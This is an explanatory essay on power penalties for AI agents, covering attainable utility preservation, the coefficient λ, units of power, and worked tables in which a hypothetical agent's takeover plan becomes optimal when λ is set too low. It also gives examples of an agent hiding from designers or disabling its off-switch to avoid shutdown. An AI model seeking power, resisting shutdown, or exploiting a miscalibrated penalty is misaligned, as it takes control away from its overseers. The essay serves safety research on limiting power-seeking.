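# Setting the strength and units of a penalty on an AI agent's power

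## What a power penalty is and what has to be set

A power penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent becomes more able to achieve its goals. The idea comes from research on side effects, which are damage an agent does while pursuing its goal because its reward doesn't account for that damage. Designers rarely manage to write a reward that covers everything they value, and an agent that pursues an incomplete reward hard enough may do irreparable harm. A power penalty leaves the reward incomplete but discourages the agent from increasing its own abilities. Alex Turner, who developed much of the theory, describes the aim in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), as smart agents that have limited impact and do not seek power on their own, even if nobody has fully solved the problem of giving them the right goals.

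Two settings determine the strength of a power penalty. The coefficient is the amount of task reward the agent loses per unit of power, and the unit is the quantity the designer uses to measure the power gain. Both make sense only under the standard model of an agent that acts for reward.

### The agent and what it can attain

The model is a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. A reward function R gives that choice a score, R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state.

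A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less by multiplying each reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 10 in total.

The value of a state, V(s), is the largest discounted total that the agent can expect from that state if it chooses as well as possible from there on. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total the agent can expect if it must take action a first and may choose freely afterwards:

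Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

V(s) is the Q-value of the best action available in s. Every reward function has its own Q and V, because the same state can be good for one goal and bad for another.

Turner calls this best total attainable utility: the highest expected discounted reward an agent could collect from a given situation under a given reward function. It depends on what the agent could do if it tried, whether or not it tries. His *Deducing Impact* (2019) gives the example of a traffic jam, which matters a lot to a commuter who is running late and hardly at all to anyone else. Before the jam, the commuter could have reached the office by nine. Now she can't, whichever route she takes, so her attainable utility for punctuality has dropped. Her attainable utility for listening to the radio is as high as before.

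Power is the general ability to achieve goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate it with money, which helps with many goals, and with a physically restrained person, who can pursue very few. They define a state's power as its average attainable utility over a distribution of reward functions, with two corrections. They subtract the current state's reward, which the agent can't control, and multiply the result by (1 − γ)/γ, which turns a running total into roughly a per-step average and stops it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

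Suppose the reward of each state is a random draw between 0 and 1. A state in which the agent is stuck forever has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can move to the better of two places and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Extra options raise the agent's power even though nobody has specified its goal.

A penalty can measure power by attainable utility for a few reward functions, or for only one, instead of using the full average. Reward functions used only to measure power in this way are called auxiliary reward functions, and the agent earns nothing by satisfying them.

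### The general form

Written out, a power penalty changes the agent's reward to

R(s, a) − λ × (change in power ÷ unit)

The first term is the task reward. The penalty that follows has three parts: the measured change in power, the unit that divides it, and the coefficient λ that converts the result into units of task reward.

The best-known version is attainable utility preservation, or AUP, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*. They assume that the agent always has a no-op action, written ∅, which consists of doing nothing for one step. For each auxiliary reward function they take the gap between the Q-value of the proposed action and the Q-value of the no-op, ignore its sign, and add up the gaps:

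change in power = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The raw sum means little by itself, because multiplying an auxiliary reward function by 100 also multiplies its Q-values by 100 without changing the best way to pursue it. The sum is therefore divided by a unit. One unit used in experiments is the total attainable utility the agent would have after doing nothing, Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅). Other units are possible, and the choice affects how the penalty behaves. If the total after doing nothing is 10 and an action would raise a single auxiliary Q-value by 2, the scaled change is 0.2, and with λ = 0.5 the agent loses 0.1 of task reward for taking the action.

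The penalty compares an action with doing nothing because doing nothing doesn't mess anything up, as Turner and the host, Daniel Filan, explained in a 2021 interview on the AI-safety podcast AXRP. In many environments, designers can still correct an idle agent and give it a better goal. The comparison starts afresh at every step from the agent's current state, so the agent is never penalized for doing nothing. A comparison with the world's starting state would penalize the agent even for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Turner added that some environments offer no way of doing nothing, so the designer has to pick another harmless action for the comparison. The broader term "reference action" covers both cases.

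AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An earlier method, relative reachability, penalized only losses, which makes sense if the concern is damage such as broken vases. But suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off, and the agent predicts that they will succeed if it does nothing. If it hides somewhere in the factory, it stays in operation, and its attainable utility is higher than if it had done nothing. Turner and colleagues point out that a rule penalizing only losses would not penalize hiding.

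The overall shape is older than AUP. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave their AI the utility function

U = u − μR

Here u is the active goal, such as curing cancer or filtering spam. R is the penalty, although elsewhere the letter stands for reward, and μ is a scaling factor with the same role as λ. Any unit is part of how R is defined. R penalizes change in the world at large, whereas AUP penalizes change in the agent's abilities. In one version, the designers list millions or billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty grows with the difference between the probabilities of those facts in worlds where the AI was turned on and in worlds where it never was. The worlds without the AI have the same role as the no-op.

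Armstrong and Levinstein also say that the active goal u should have an upper limit, that performance close to that limit should be fairly easy to reach, and that the penalty should have no limit. If u had no upper limit, the AI could accept a very large penalty in exchange for a still larger gain on its task.

### Why charge for power

A power penalty applies to everything that makes an agent more able to reach its goals, including many harmless things, which looks wasteful. The case for it rests on what Turner calls the catastrophic convergence conjecture. It holds that when an agent's goal differs from what people want, the best plan for that goal tends to be catastrophic, usually because gaining power serves the goal. In a short talk published under his screen name, TurnTrout, he said more bluntly that if an unaligned goal causes a catastrophe, power-seeking is the reason. Nobody has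 proved the conjecture. The reasoning behind it has three steps.

People with energy, time and working institutions can usually make a tolerable future out of most circumstances, so their attainable utility stays reasonably high as long as they keep control over what happens next. On this view, a catastrophe is an event that destroys that control, so an outcome that people dislike but can still reverse doesn't count.

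Power is useful for nearly any goal, and beyond some point one agent's power comes at the expense of everyone else's. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) groups self-preservation, resources, information and better cognition as ways to increase the power to achieve goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and colleagues, proves that in environments with certain symmetries, including many in which someone can shut down or destroy the agent, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. It also cites Marvin Minsky's example of a machine whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Without any hostility, such a machine might rationally turn the whole planet, people included, into computing hardware because it could use the material.

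The last step is that an agent has little reason to take control away from people other than to gain power. The conjecture excludes agents whose goals include harm for its own sake. Any other agent would disempower people only because doing so helps it achieve its goals. If so, an agent that gains nothing from becoming more powerful has no motive to take over.

The conjecture concerns one capable agent and the plans its goal makes attractive. It does not apply to every unaligned goal, since some are harmless, such as one that the agent serves best by doing nothing. It also excludes accidents, such as an AI mismanaging a power grid and so setting off a war, and the combined effect of many agents that different firms deploy at once. A penalty needs the stronger reading of the conjecture, in which removing the power gain also removes the catastrophe, because a statistical link between the two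 would not be enough.

A power penalty appeals to designers because they have little to specify. It uses only the agent's own attainable utilities, which an agent planning for reward computes or estimates anyway. Designers do not have to specify what counts as a person or as harm, as they would for a rule against harming people.

### Too little and too much

A power penalty doesn't help if it is the wrong size. Overman and Bayati (2026) write in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that, for penalty methods in general, too little conservatism permits unsafe actions and too much paralyzes the agent. The following example uses invented numbers. Each plan is a single choice with one total reward and one scaled gain in power, and the agent picks the plan with the highest net score.

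| Plan | Task reward | Scaled power gain | Net at λ = 0.1 | Net at λ = 1 | Net at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improve the factory a little | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Take over | 3 | 9 | 2.1 | −6 | −51 |

At λ = 0.1, the takeover scores highest even after the penalty. At λ = 1, the agent improves the factory, as intended. At λ = 6, the penalty on even the modest plan exceeds its reward, so the agent does nothing.

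If the agent gets better at planning, it might discover a way to make the takeover worth 30 instead of 3, for the same scaled gain in power. At λ = 1, the takeover would then net 21, compared with 0.8 for the factory. A setting that was safe would have become unsafe, even though the designers had changed nothing. Real cases may differ, because a more ambitious takeover might also bring a larger gain in power and so a larger penalty, and the unit may change too.

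Designers have to determine whether some choice of coefficient λ and unit makes the agent's best plan useful without making it catastrophic, and whether that choice stays adequate as the agent's abilities and the available rewards grow. They also have to find it without first running the agent at a setting that is too low, because nobody could raise λ after a successful takeover.

The argument at first assumes that the agent finds and follows the best possible plan for the penalized reward. Turner and colleagues make the same assumption in *Conservative Agency*, where they study the consequences of the optimal policy and leave mistakes during training to other methods. Under this assumption, the size of the penalty can be calculated, but trained models might not pursue their reward at all.

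## The coefficient as a price on power

λ acts as a price on power for an agent that always follows the plan with the best penalized reward. Extra power is worthwhile to such an agent only if it increases task reward by more than it increases the penalty.

Turner worked out the consequences of such a price in a post under his screen name. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, scores whole plans instead of single steps. A plan's reward, u, is its discounted task reward added up from start to finish. Its power, p, is the discounted total of its power changes, after division by the unit and before multiplication by λ. Since the same λ multiplies the penalty at every step, the plan's net score is

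u − λp

and the agent chooses the plan with the highest score. The post uses the inverse, R = 1/λ, and divides power by it, so a rising R means a falling λ.

### When one plan overtakes another

Suppose plan B brings more reward than plan A but also more power. B has the higher net score when

u(B) − λp(B) > u(A) − λp(A)

Moving the λ terms to one side and dividing by the extra power, p(B) − p(A), gives

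λ < (u(B) − u(A)) / (p(B) − p(A))

B is therefore better when λ is below the extra reward divided by the extra power. A is better when λ is above that ratio, and the plans tie when λ equals it.

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of agents under a penalty of this form. It penalizes the power teammates have over an agent, measured as the reward the agent could lose if a teammate turned against it for one step. In their simplest game, one move earns 3, but a hostile partner could destroy all of it. A safer move earns 2 whatever the partner does. The net scores are 3 − 3λ and 2, so the safer move is better once λ exceeds 1/3.

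A larger version of the game has five sensible moves, which earn 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 and expose the agent to losses of 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.5 and 0. Applying the rule to neighboring moves shows that the best move changes at λ = 1, 0.67, 0.4 and 0.2. Both training methods that Li and Dennis tested found the best move at every λ they sampled between 0 and 1, so trained agents' choices match the rule, at least in games this small.

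The rule also explains a result from the AUP experiments in *Conservative Agency*. In most of those small grid worlds, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It then can't collect any auxiliary reward, so it loses all the attainable utility it would have had after doing nothing. AUP penalizes losses as well as gains, and it uses that same total as the unit, so the penalty for finishing is exactly one unit before it is multiplied by λ. The net reward for finishing is therefore 1 − λ, and Turner and colleagues point out that the agent never reaches the goal when λ is above 1.

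### Four plans and three switches

With more than two plans, the agent's choice depends on which plan overtakes the current best one first. The table below shows four plans with invented numbers and their net scores at four values of λ. The best score in each column is in bold.

| Plan | Reward | Power | Net at λ = 1 | Net at λ = 0.1 | Net at λ = 0.03 | Net at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
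| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful plan | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 | **0.5** | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Ambitious but acceptable plan | 0.8 | 4 | −3.2 | 0.4 | **0.68** | 0.76 |
| Takeover | 1.0 | 20 | −19 | −1 | 0.4 | **0.8** |

When λ is high enough, doing nothing is best. Compared with doing nothing, the useful plan gains 0.6 units of reward per unit of power, the ambitious plan 0.2 and the takeover 0.05. As λ is lowered, the useful plan is therefore the first to become best, once λ falls below 0.6.

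Once the useful plan is best, the other plans have to beat it. The ambitious plan adds 0.2 of reward for 3 more units of power, a ratio of 0.067. The takeover adds 0.4 for 19 more units, a ratio of 0.021. The ambitious plan has the higher ratio, so it becomes best first, when the coefficient falls to 0.067. The takeover then has to beat the ambitious plan. It adds 0.2 more reward for 16 more units of power, so it becomes best when the coefficient falls to 0.0125.

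| λ at the switch | Old best plan | New best plan | Extra reward | Extra power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Do nothing | Useful plan | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.067 | Useful plan | Ambitious plan | 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.0125 | Ambitious plan | Takeover | 0.2 | 16 |

Any λ between 0.0125 and 0.6 makes the agent do something useful without taking over. The top of that range is easy to calculate. Overman and Bayati prove that their agent always falls back on the reference action once λ reaches the largest ratio of extra utility to penalty that any other action has when compared with the reference action. In the example, that ratio is 0.6. The bottom of the range is harder to calculate because it depends on what the agent could do instead of taking over.

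### Why the average ratio misleads

Whether the agent chooses a plan depends on the plan's marginal ratio, which is the extra reward per extra unit of power compared with the best alternative. The average ratio, total reward divided by total power, only shows whether the plan beats doing nothing. The ambitious plan has an average ratio of 0.2, so at λ = 0.1 it beats doing nothing, with a net score of 0.4. But the useful plan scores 0.5, so the agent chooses that instead. A designer who wants the ambitious plan needs to set λ below 0.1.

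For the takeover, the same mistake makes the required λ look higher than it is. Going by the average ratio, λ has to stay above 0.05, but any value above 0.0125 is enough to keep the agent from choosing the takeover. At λ = 0.03, the takeover's net score is 0.4, well above zero, but the agent still doesn't choose it because the ambitious plan scores 0.68.

That margin of safety depends on the agent having a better alternative to the takeover. If the agent could not carry out the ambitious plan, the takeover would become best at a coefficient of 0.021. If it could not carry out the useful plan either, the takeover would become best at 0.05. A productive plan that needs little power makes a takeover less attractive because the takeover would add less reward.

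This lets designers set a bound on λ without a full list of plans. They can compare the takeover with any one lower-power plan they are sure the agent has. If λ is above the resulting ratio, the takeover cannot be the best plan. Finding more plans can lower this threshold but cannot raise it. Designers still need to know, at least roughly, how much reward and power the takeover would bring.

TurnTrout illustrates the difference between the two ratios with odd jobs, where hours stand for power and dollars for reward. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four hours. The route averages $11.25 an hour, but its three extra hours bring in only $25, or $8.33 each, so it is the better job only for someone who values an hour at less than $8.33. Someone who values an hour at $11 would come out $9 ahead on the lawn and $1 ahead on the route.

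Health economists know this mistake well, though they usually invert the ratio to give cost per unit of benefit. *Re-interpreting the data on the cost and effectiveness of population screening* (Graves, McKinnon and colleagues, 2005) cites a 1975 analysis by Neuhauser and Lewicki of repeated stool tests for colorectal cancer. Testing each sample up to six times finds every case at an average cost of $2,451 per case. The sixth test costs $47 million for each additional case it finds, because the first five have already found nearly all of them.

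Graves and colleagues then checked an Australian study that had used average ratios to support colonoscopy screening. Using the marginal comparison, they found that the policy would waste 17 to 87 million Australian dollars a year and lose 33 to 1,322 years of life.

### The order in which plans become best

On a graph with λ on the horizontal axis, each plan's net score is a line that starts at the plan's reward, where λ = 0, and slopes down at a rate equal to the plan's power. Doing nothing has a flat line at zero, and the takeover has the steepest line. At any λ, the agent chooses the plan whose line is highest.

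TurnTrout proves that each plan is best on at most one unbroken interval of λ. To see why, suppose plan A is best at two values of λ, and take any value between them. A's lead over a rival B is

(u(A) − u(B)) − λ(p(A) − p(B))

This is a straight line in λ. Since A is best at both ends, the lead is at least zero at both ends, and so it is at least zero everywhere between them. The same argument applies to every rival, so A is best at every λ in between.

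An equivalent result holds for competing objectives in general, not just power. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Bachtler, 2026) proves that, for any number of objectives, the weights that make a given outcome optimal form a convex set, meaning one without gaps or dents. Bachtler calls such facts folklore, meaning that people in the field accept and use them without a general proof to cite.

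As λ falls, the highest line gets steeper, so each new best plan has more reward and more power than the one before. If every catastrophic plan needs more power than every acceptable plan, the acceptable plans come first, and a single value of λ separates them from the catastrophic ones. But a catastrophic plan that needs little power can become best while λ is still high, before some acceptable plans do.

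At a high enough λ, the agent chooses the plan with the least power, breaking ties by choosing the one with the most reward. TurnTrout notes that this holds however much reward the agent gives up. For example, the agent would choose a plan with no reward and a power of 0.99 over a plan with a billion units of reward and a power of 1, though by the switching rule, λ would have to exceed 100 billion.

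At the other end, when λ is low enough, the agent picks the plan with the most reward, as it would with no penalty, and the penalty only breaks ties. In the four-plan example this happens when λ is below 0.0125. At λ = 0.01 the agent incurs a penalty of 0.2 and takes over anyway, so a designer who adds a small penalty as a precaution may gain nothing.

Some plans are not best at any λ. TurnTrout calls a plan dominated if another plan has more reward and no more power. The agent would never choose a clumsy takeover with a reward of 0.7 and a power of 20, because the ambitious plan has more reward and a fifth of the power.

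As λ falls, the agent also gains less reward per unit of extra power at each switch, from 0.6 at the first switch in the example to 0.067 at the second and 0.0125 at the third. This is because the agent takes the option with the best ratio of extra reward to extra power first. Going from nothing to the ambitious plan adds four units of power and brings an average reward of 0.2 per unit. The first unit, which gets the agent as far as the useful plan, brings 0.6, so the other three must average less than 0.2.

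The theorem covers only the plans that become best at some λ, so it gives limited reassurance that a takeover will usually be a poor deal by the time it comes up. A plan may never become best even though no other plan dominates it. Suppose the agent has a fifth plan with a reward of 0.7 and a power of 3. No other plan in the example earns more with so little power. But the useful plan scores higher at any λ above 0.05, and the ambitious plan scores higher at any λ below 0.1. Together these ranges cover every λ, so the fifth plan is never best.

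Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, warn about the same problem in deep learning. With a fixed penalty coefficient, the optimum can only lie on the outer, convex edge of the trade-off between the objective and the penalized quantity. In their example, every coefficient below 1 leads to one extreme, every coefficient above 1 leads to the other, and no coefficient gives a result in between.

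A power penalty could have no workable coefficient if power brought increasing returns. Suppose that, relative to doing nothing, the useful plan had a reward of 0.1 and a power of 4, the ambitious plan 0.3 and 10, and the takeover 1.0 and 20. Their ratios of reward to power would be 0.025, 0.03 and 0.05. As the coefficient λ fell, the agent would go straight from doing nothing to taking over, and no value of λ would produce useful work. Whether a workable λ exists therefore depends on the available plans, particularly on whether modest plans get most of the reward for a small share of the power.

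The ordering results hold for any finite list of plans in which each plan has a reward and a non-negative power. TurnTrout notes that the theorems would still hold if the word "plan" were replaced with a nonsense word. The results are therefore no evidence that a particular measure of power gives takeovers a high score. If the measure gave the takeover in the four-plan example a power of 2 instead of 20, the takeover would be best at every λ below 0.4, and the ambitious plan would never be best.

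Working out the full order is also impractical for a real agent, which has far too many plans to list. TurnTrout's buffer theorem instead uses a few bounds on the reward and power of acceptable and catastrophic plans.

### The price and the hard limit

Instead of setting a price, a designer can set a hard limit, so that the agent maximizes reward among plans whose power is at most some amount c. The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces this limit with a price λ, called the multiplier, and maximizes u − λ(p − c). This ranks the plans exactly as the power penalty does, because λc is the same for every plan. Everett (1963) showed in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* that the method works for any set of options, even when the functions aren't smooth. His main theorem, which Brooks and Geoffrion (1966) restate in *Finding Everett's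 Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, is that a plan that is best at some price is also best among all plans that use no more power than it does. For example, the ambitious plan is best at λ = 0.03, so it is also best under a limit of 4 units. The converse can fail, since the fifth plan above is best under a limit of 3 units but isn't best at any price. Economists call the multiplier a shadow price because it measures how much the best result would improve if the limit were slightly looser, as Bariya (2026) explains in *Duality in Optimization*. For a power penalty, λ is the reward that one more unit of permitted power would be worth to the agent. With only a few plans, this price isn't unique, and any λ between 0.0125 and 0.067 gives the same plan as the limit of 4 units.

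Designers can state a limit directly because it is in units of power. A price depends on the scale of the rewards as well as the scale of power. If the designers multiply all the rewards by 10, every switching point becomes 10 times as high. Ramirez and colleagues write that a coefficient "has no meaning on its own" and that there is no straightforward way to choose a starting value. They describe a search, which took seven rounds of training, for the coefficient that would leave a neural network with half its parameters.

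The unit of power matters as much as the scale of the rewards. At λ = 0.1, the agent in the four-plan example chooses the useful plan. If the designers measured power in units 10 times as large, the takeover would count as 2 units instead of 20, and the power figures for the other plans would also be divided by 10. The agent would then take over, even though its options and λ were the same.

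## Units taken from a reference action

A raw change in power has the units of the auxiliary reward function used to measure it, and those units are arbitrary. Unless the change is divided by a unit, multiplying the function by 100 would make the penalty 100 times as large at the same λ, even though the same behavior would still earn the most reward under that function.

The designers could also add a constant payment to every step. The agent would collect it whatever it did, so the best policy would again stay the same. Overman and Bayati say that auxiliary rewards have meaning only up to positive affine transformations, which means multiplying by a positive number c and adding a constant b. A payment of b at every step forever has a discounted total of b/(1 − γ), so the transformation changes each Q-value to

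c × (old Q-value) + b/(1 − γ)

The penalty is the difference between two Q-values. Both contain the term b/(1 − γ), which cancels, but the factor c remains:

new change in power = c × (old change in power)

To remove c, designers can divide by another quantity that c multiplies in the same way. They can get one by asking what the agent could attain after some reference action. (The constant cancels only if the agent goes on collecting it forever. If an episode can end, or if people can switch the agent off, a constant payment makes staying in operation more valuable, which can change the best policy.)

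### The do-nothing total

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues call the unit SCALE. In their experiments, SCALE is the total attainable utility after doing nothing, Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the penalty depends on the size of a change as a fraction of that total. The agent loses λ of task reward for a change as large as the total, and λ/10 for a change a tenth as large. Multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by c multiplies both the change and the total by c, so the penalty stays the same.

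Adding a constant b to the reward from each auxiliary function changes the penalty. The change in power stays the same, but the unit increases by b/(1 − γ) for each function. The experiments used a discount factor γ of 0.996, so an extra reward of 1 per step would add 250 to the unit for each function. This would weaken the penalty, even though the functions would still favor the same behavior.

Turner and colleagues allow this unit only when all the auxiliary rewards are positive. This keeps the unit above zero but doesn't determine its size, since rewards between 0 and 1 can describe the same goal as rewards between 1 and 2.

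### The penalty of a mild action

Turner and colleagues also suggest dividing by the penalty of some mild action:

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, mild action) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

λ is then the task reward the agent loses for changing its abilities as much as the mild action would. For a factory robot, the mild action might be moving one pallet across the floor. At λ = 0.01, a plan that changes the robot's abilities 50 times as much as moving a pallet costs 0.5.

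This unit and the change it divides are both differences between Q-values. Adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards therefore affects neither, and multiplying the rewards by c scales both equally, so their ratio doesn't change. Turner and colleagues prove that a penalty with such a unit stays the same under any positive affine transformation of the auxiliary rewards.

This example uses invented numbers, with a discount factor of 0.99 and one auxiliary function. The agent could attain 50 on that function after doing nothing, 60 after the action it is considering and 50.5 after the mild action.

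| Auxiliary reward | Q, doing nothing | Q, proposed action | Q, mild action | Change ÷ do-nothing total | Change ÷ mild-action penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 60 | 50.5 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Multiplied by 100 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 5,050 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Plus 1 per step | 150 | 160 | 150.5 | 0.067 | 20 |
| Minus 0.4 per step | 10 | 20 | 10.5 | 1 | 20 |

The same behavior is optimal under all four versions of the auxiliary reward. But when the do-nothing total is the unit, the penalty for the proposed action is 15 times as high in the last row as in the row above it.

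The table also shows that a value of λ means little without its unit. With the original rewards and λ = 0.67, the do-nothing total gives a penalty of 0.134. To get the same penalty with the mild-action unit, the designers would have to set λ to 0.0067.

The proof assumes that the designers transform all the auxiliary functions in the same way. If they rescale only one of several functions, neither unit corrects for it. Suppose an action changes each of two Q-values by 2, and the agent could attain 10 and 40 on the two functions after doing nothing. The scaled change is 4/50, or 0.08. If the designers multiply only the first function by 100, the changes become 200 and 2, the total attainable value becomes 1,040, and the scaled change rises to 0.19. They can avoid this by dividing each function's change by that function's own unit and then averaging. The scaled changes are then 0.2 and 0.05,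 and their average is 0.125 both before and after the rescaling.

The mild-action unit has its own weakness, because an action can be mild in one situation and drastic in another. Pushing a pallet in the middle of an empty floor does little, but the same push at the edge of a loading dock might wreck a machine that many auxiliary goals depend on. The unit would then be huge, and the penalty for anything else the robot might do at that moment would be small.

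### The paperclip device and the budget N

An earlier version of AUP already contained a defense against this. In a 2018 post, TurnTrout proposed that designers build a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip whenever the agent sends it a signal. At each step, the agent estimates how much sending the signal would change its attainable utilities. The result is the impact unit. Task utility in this version always lies between 0 and 1, and the agent maximizes

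task utility − Σ (penalty of each action) ÷ (N × impact unit)

N has the role of 1/λ, so the agent loses 1/N of task utility for each paperclip's worth of change.

N also works as a budget. If one action has a penalty of more than N impact units, the penalty lowers the agent's score by more than 1, which is more than any task can add. Doing nothing has no penalty and scores at least 0, so the agent never takes the action.

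In one of the post's examples, an agent expects, with 95% probability, that a person will switch it off. Disabling the off-switch would change its attainable utility by 0.95, averaged over three goals. With N = 1 and an impact unit of 0.5, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1.9, so the agent leaves it alone. At N = 2, the penalty would fall to 0.95, and the budget would no longer rule the action out. The example uses 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple, and making a real paperclip should change attainable utility much less. With an impact unit of 0.001, disabling the switch would use up 950 units, so the budget would exclude it at any N below 950.

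To guard against a reference action that happens to have a large effect, TurnTrout would compute the penalty for perhaps 50 similar actions and take the smallest nonzero result. The agent would also keep a running minimum of the nonzero units it calculates. The aim is a unit no larger than the true impact of making a paperclip. If the estimate is too low, the penalty will be too large, which is the safer mistake.

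The impact unit is the penalty of an action, so adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards doesn't change it, apart from the shutdown complication mentioned above.

Designers would start with a small N and raise it one step at a time until the agent did something useful. Going from N = 1 to N = 2 halves the penalty on a given amount of power, while going from 100 to 101 lowers it by about 1%. A very small impact unit gives designers finer control because the first useful plans then appear at a high N, where each step changes the penalty less.

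TurnTrout acknowledged that nobody knows which new plans the next step will allow until they try it and agreed with a critic that the procedure invites people to be greedy. An agent that is already useful at N = 300 might be more useful at 310, and nothing in the procedure forces anyone to stop.

A commenter on the post doubted that the agent could do anything useful. People might be comfortable with the paperclip device but slightly more likely to switch the agent off after any other action. Shutdown removes all the agent's attainable utility, so even a slight increase in its probability can change attainable utility more than making a paperclip does. Suppose the agent's attainable utility is 0.8 while it is running and the impact unit is 0.00001. An action that raises the chance of shutdown by one in a thousand changes attainable utility by 0.0008, or 80 units, so the agent could never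 take it at N = 50.

TurnTrout regarded this sensitivity as a benefit, since it would make the agent avoid actions that people might disapprove of. The commenter replied, in effect, that such safety is easy to get. A flat penalty of 1.01 on every action would meet all but one of the requirements TurnTrout had listed for a good impact measure, and an agent with that penalty would never act. Designers could raise N above 80 so that the agent acts, but that would reduce the penalty on dangerous plans just as much as on harmless ones.

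### Rescaling the task reward

The experiments in *Conservative Agency* used a default λ of 0.67, but Turner and colleagues also tested other values. At small values, side effects came back in a level where the agent can push a crate into a corner irreversibly. Above λ = 1, the agent never finished, because the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ. The unit kept this cutoff at λ = 1 even though the auxiliary functions were random and the levels differed.

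But the cutoff also depends on the reward for the goal, which happened to be 1. If reaching the goal is worth G, finishing pays

G − λ

and the agent refuses to finish when λ is above G. At λ = 0.67, a goal worth 1 leaves a net reward of 0.33. A goal worth 0.5 leaves −0.17, so the agent never finishes. A goal worth 10 leaves 9.33, and the penalty is then as weak, relative to the reward, as λ = 0.067 would be for a goal worth 1. That is a move in the direction in which the side effects came back.

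Turner and colleagues prove the general rule. If designers multiply the task reward by c and add b, they have to multiply λ by c as well. The penalized reward is then

cR + b − cλ × (change ÷ unit) = c × (R − λ × change ÷ unit) + b

This is the old penalized reward multiplied by c, plus a constant, so the best policy stays the same. If the designers keep λ fixed, the task reward grows but the penalty does not.

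None of the three units prevents this, because all of them are calculated from auxiliary rewards and correct only for the scale of those rewards, not the scale of the task reward. TurnTrout's 2018 version avoids the problem by confining task utility to the range from 0 to 1, which requires designers to know the most the task could ever be worth. If they set the top of the range at the value of a well-run factory and the agent finds a plan worth 50 factories, they have to either cap that plan's utility at 1 or rescale everything. Rescaling would reduce the well-run factory's utility to 0.02, and at the old N the agent might no longer pursue it.

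For the same reason, a coefficient that worked in one system is a poor guide to the right coefficient for another unless the unit and the reward scale both match. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a much larger set of grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, and left the unit out. They averaged the raw changes over the auxiliary functions and multiplied the average by λ, which they raised gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. They also tried final values of 0.5, 1 and 5. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

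A λ of 0.1 in SafeLife is not necessarily a lighter penalty than 0.67 in the earlier grid worlds, because the auxiliary reward in SafeLife was the output of a neural network that compressed what the agent saw into a single number. If another training run produced outputs twice as large, the penalty would also double at the same λ. The method still worked without the unit. The researchers tuned their settings on one task and used them on all four, and in each case the agent caused fewer side effects than one trained without a penalty, with reductions ranging from about a quarter to almost three-quarters.

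The scale of the penalized quantity also matters in other penalty methods. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) trained an agent to visit as much of a small grid as it could while avoiding four holes. When they lowered the cost of falling into a hole from 50 to 2, they needed a larger coefficient to get similar results, and they concluded that the right coefficient is inversely related to the scale of the cost. A power penalty behaves the same way when its unit changes, though the relation is less exact in the grid experiment because that penalty squares the excess cost.

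Setting the coefficient too high did little harm in that experiment. When Wolf and colleagues raised it from 0.005 to 100, training took 10,000 rounds instead of 2,200, but once the coefficient was large enough to keep the agent within its limit, the final behavior hardly changed. Their penalty is zero as long as the agent stays within the limit. A power penalty, by contrast, applies from the first small gain in power, which is why too high a λ leaves the agent doing nothing.

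Even methods with a free allowance can need careful tuning. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, reports that penalty methods often need large or problem-specific coefficients, which can make training noisier and the resulting agent too conservative.

### What happens to the unit as the agent grows

A unit that depends on the agent's situation will change as the agent becomes more capable. Designers might choose λ while the agent is weak and find a year later that the same λ produces a stronger or weaker penalty.

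Dividing by the do-nothing total makes the penalty weaker as the agent gains power. Suppose an agent could attain 100 after doing nothing, and an action would raise that by 10. The penalty for that action is λ/10. If the do-nothing total later grows to 10,000, the penalty for an action that adds the same 10 is λ/1,000. At λ = 0.67, the penalty falls from 0.067 to 0.00067.

The penalty is meant to protect people, and what they lose when an agent gains power doesn't shrink as the agent's existing power grows. If a gain of 10 means control of one more power station, people have one fewer power station whether the agent started with ten or a thousand. A gain of 10 may hardly matter to an agent that already has 10,000, but that doesn't justify penalizing the gain less.

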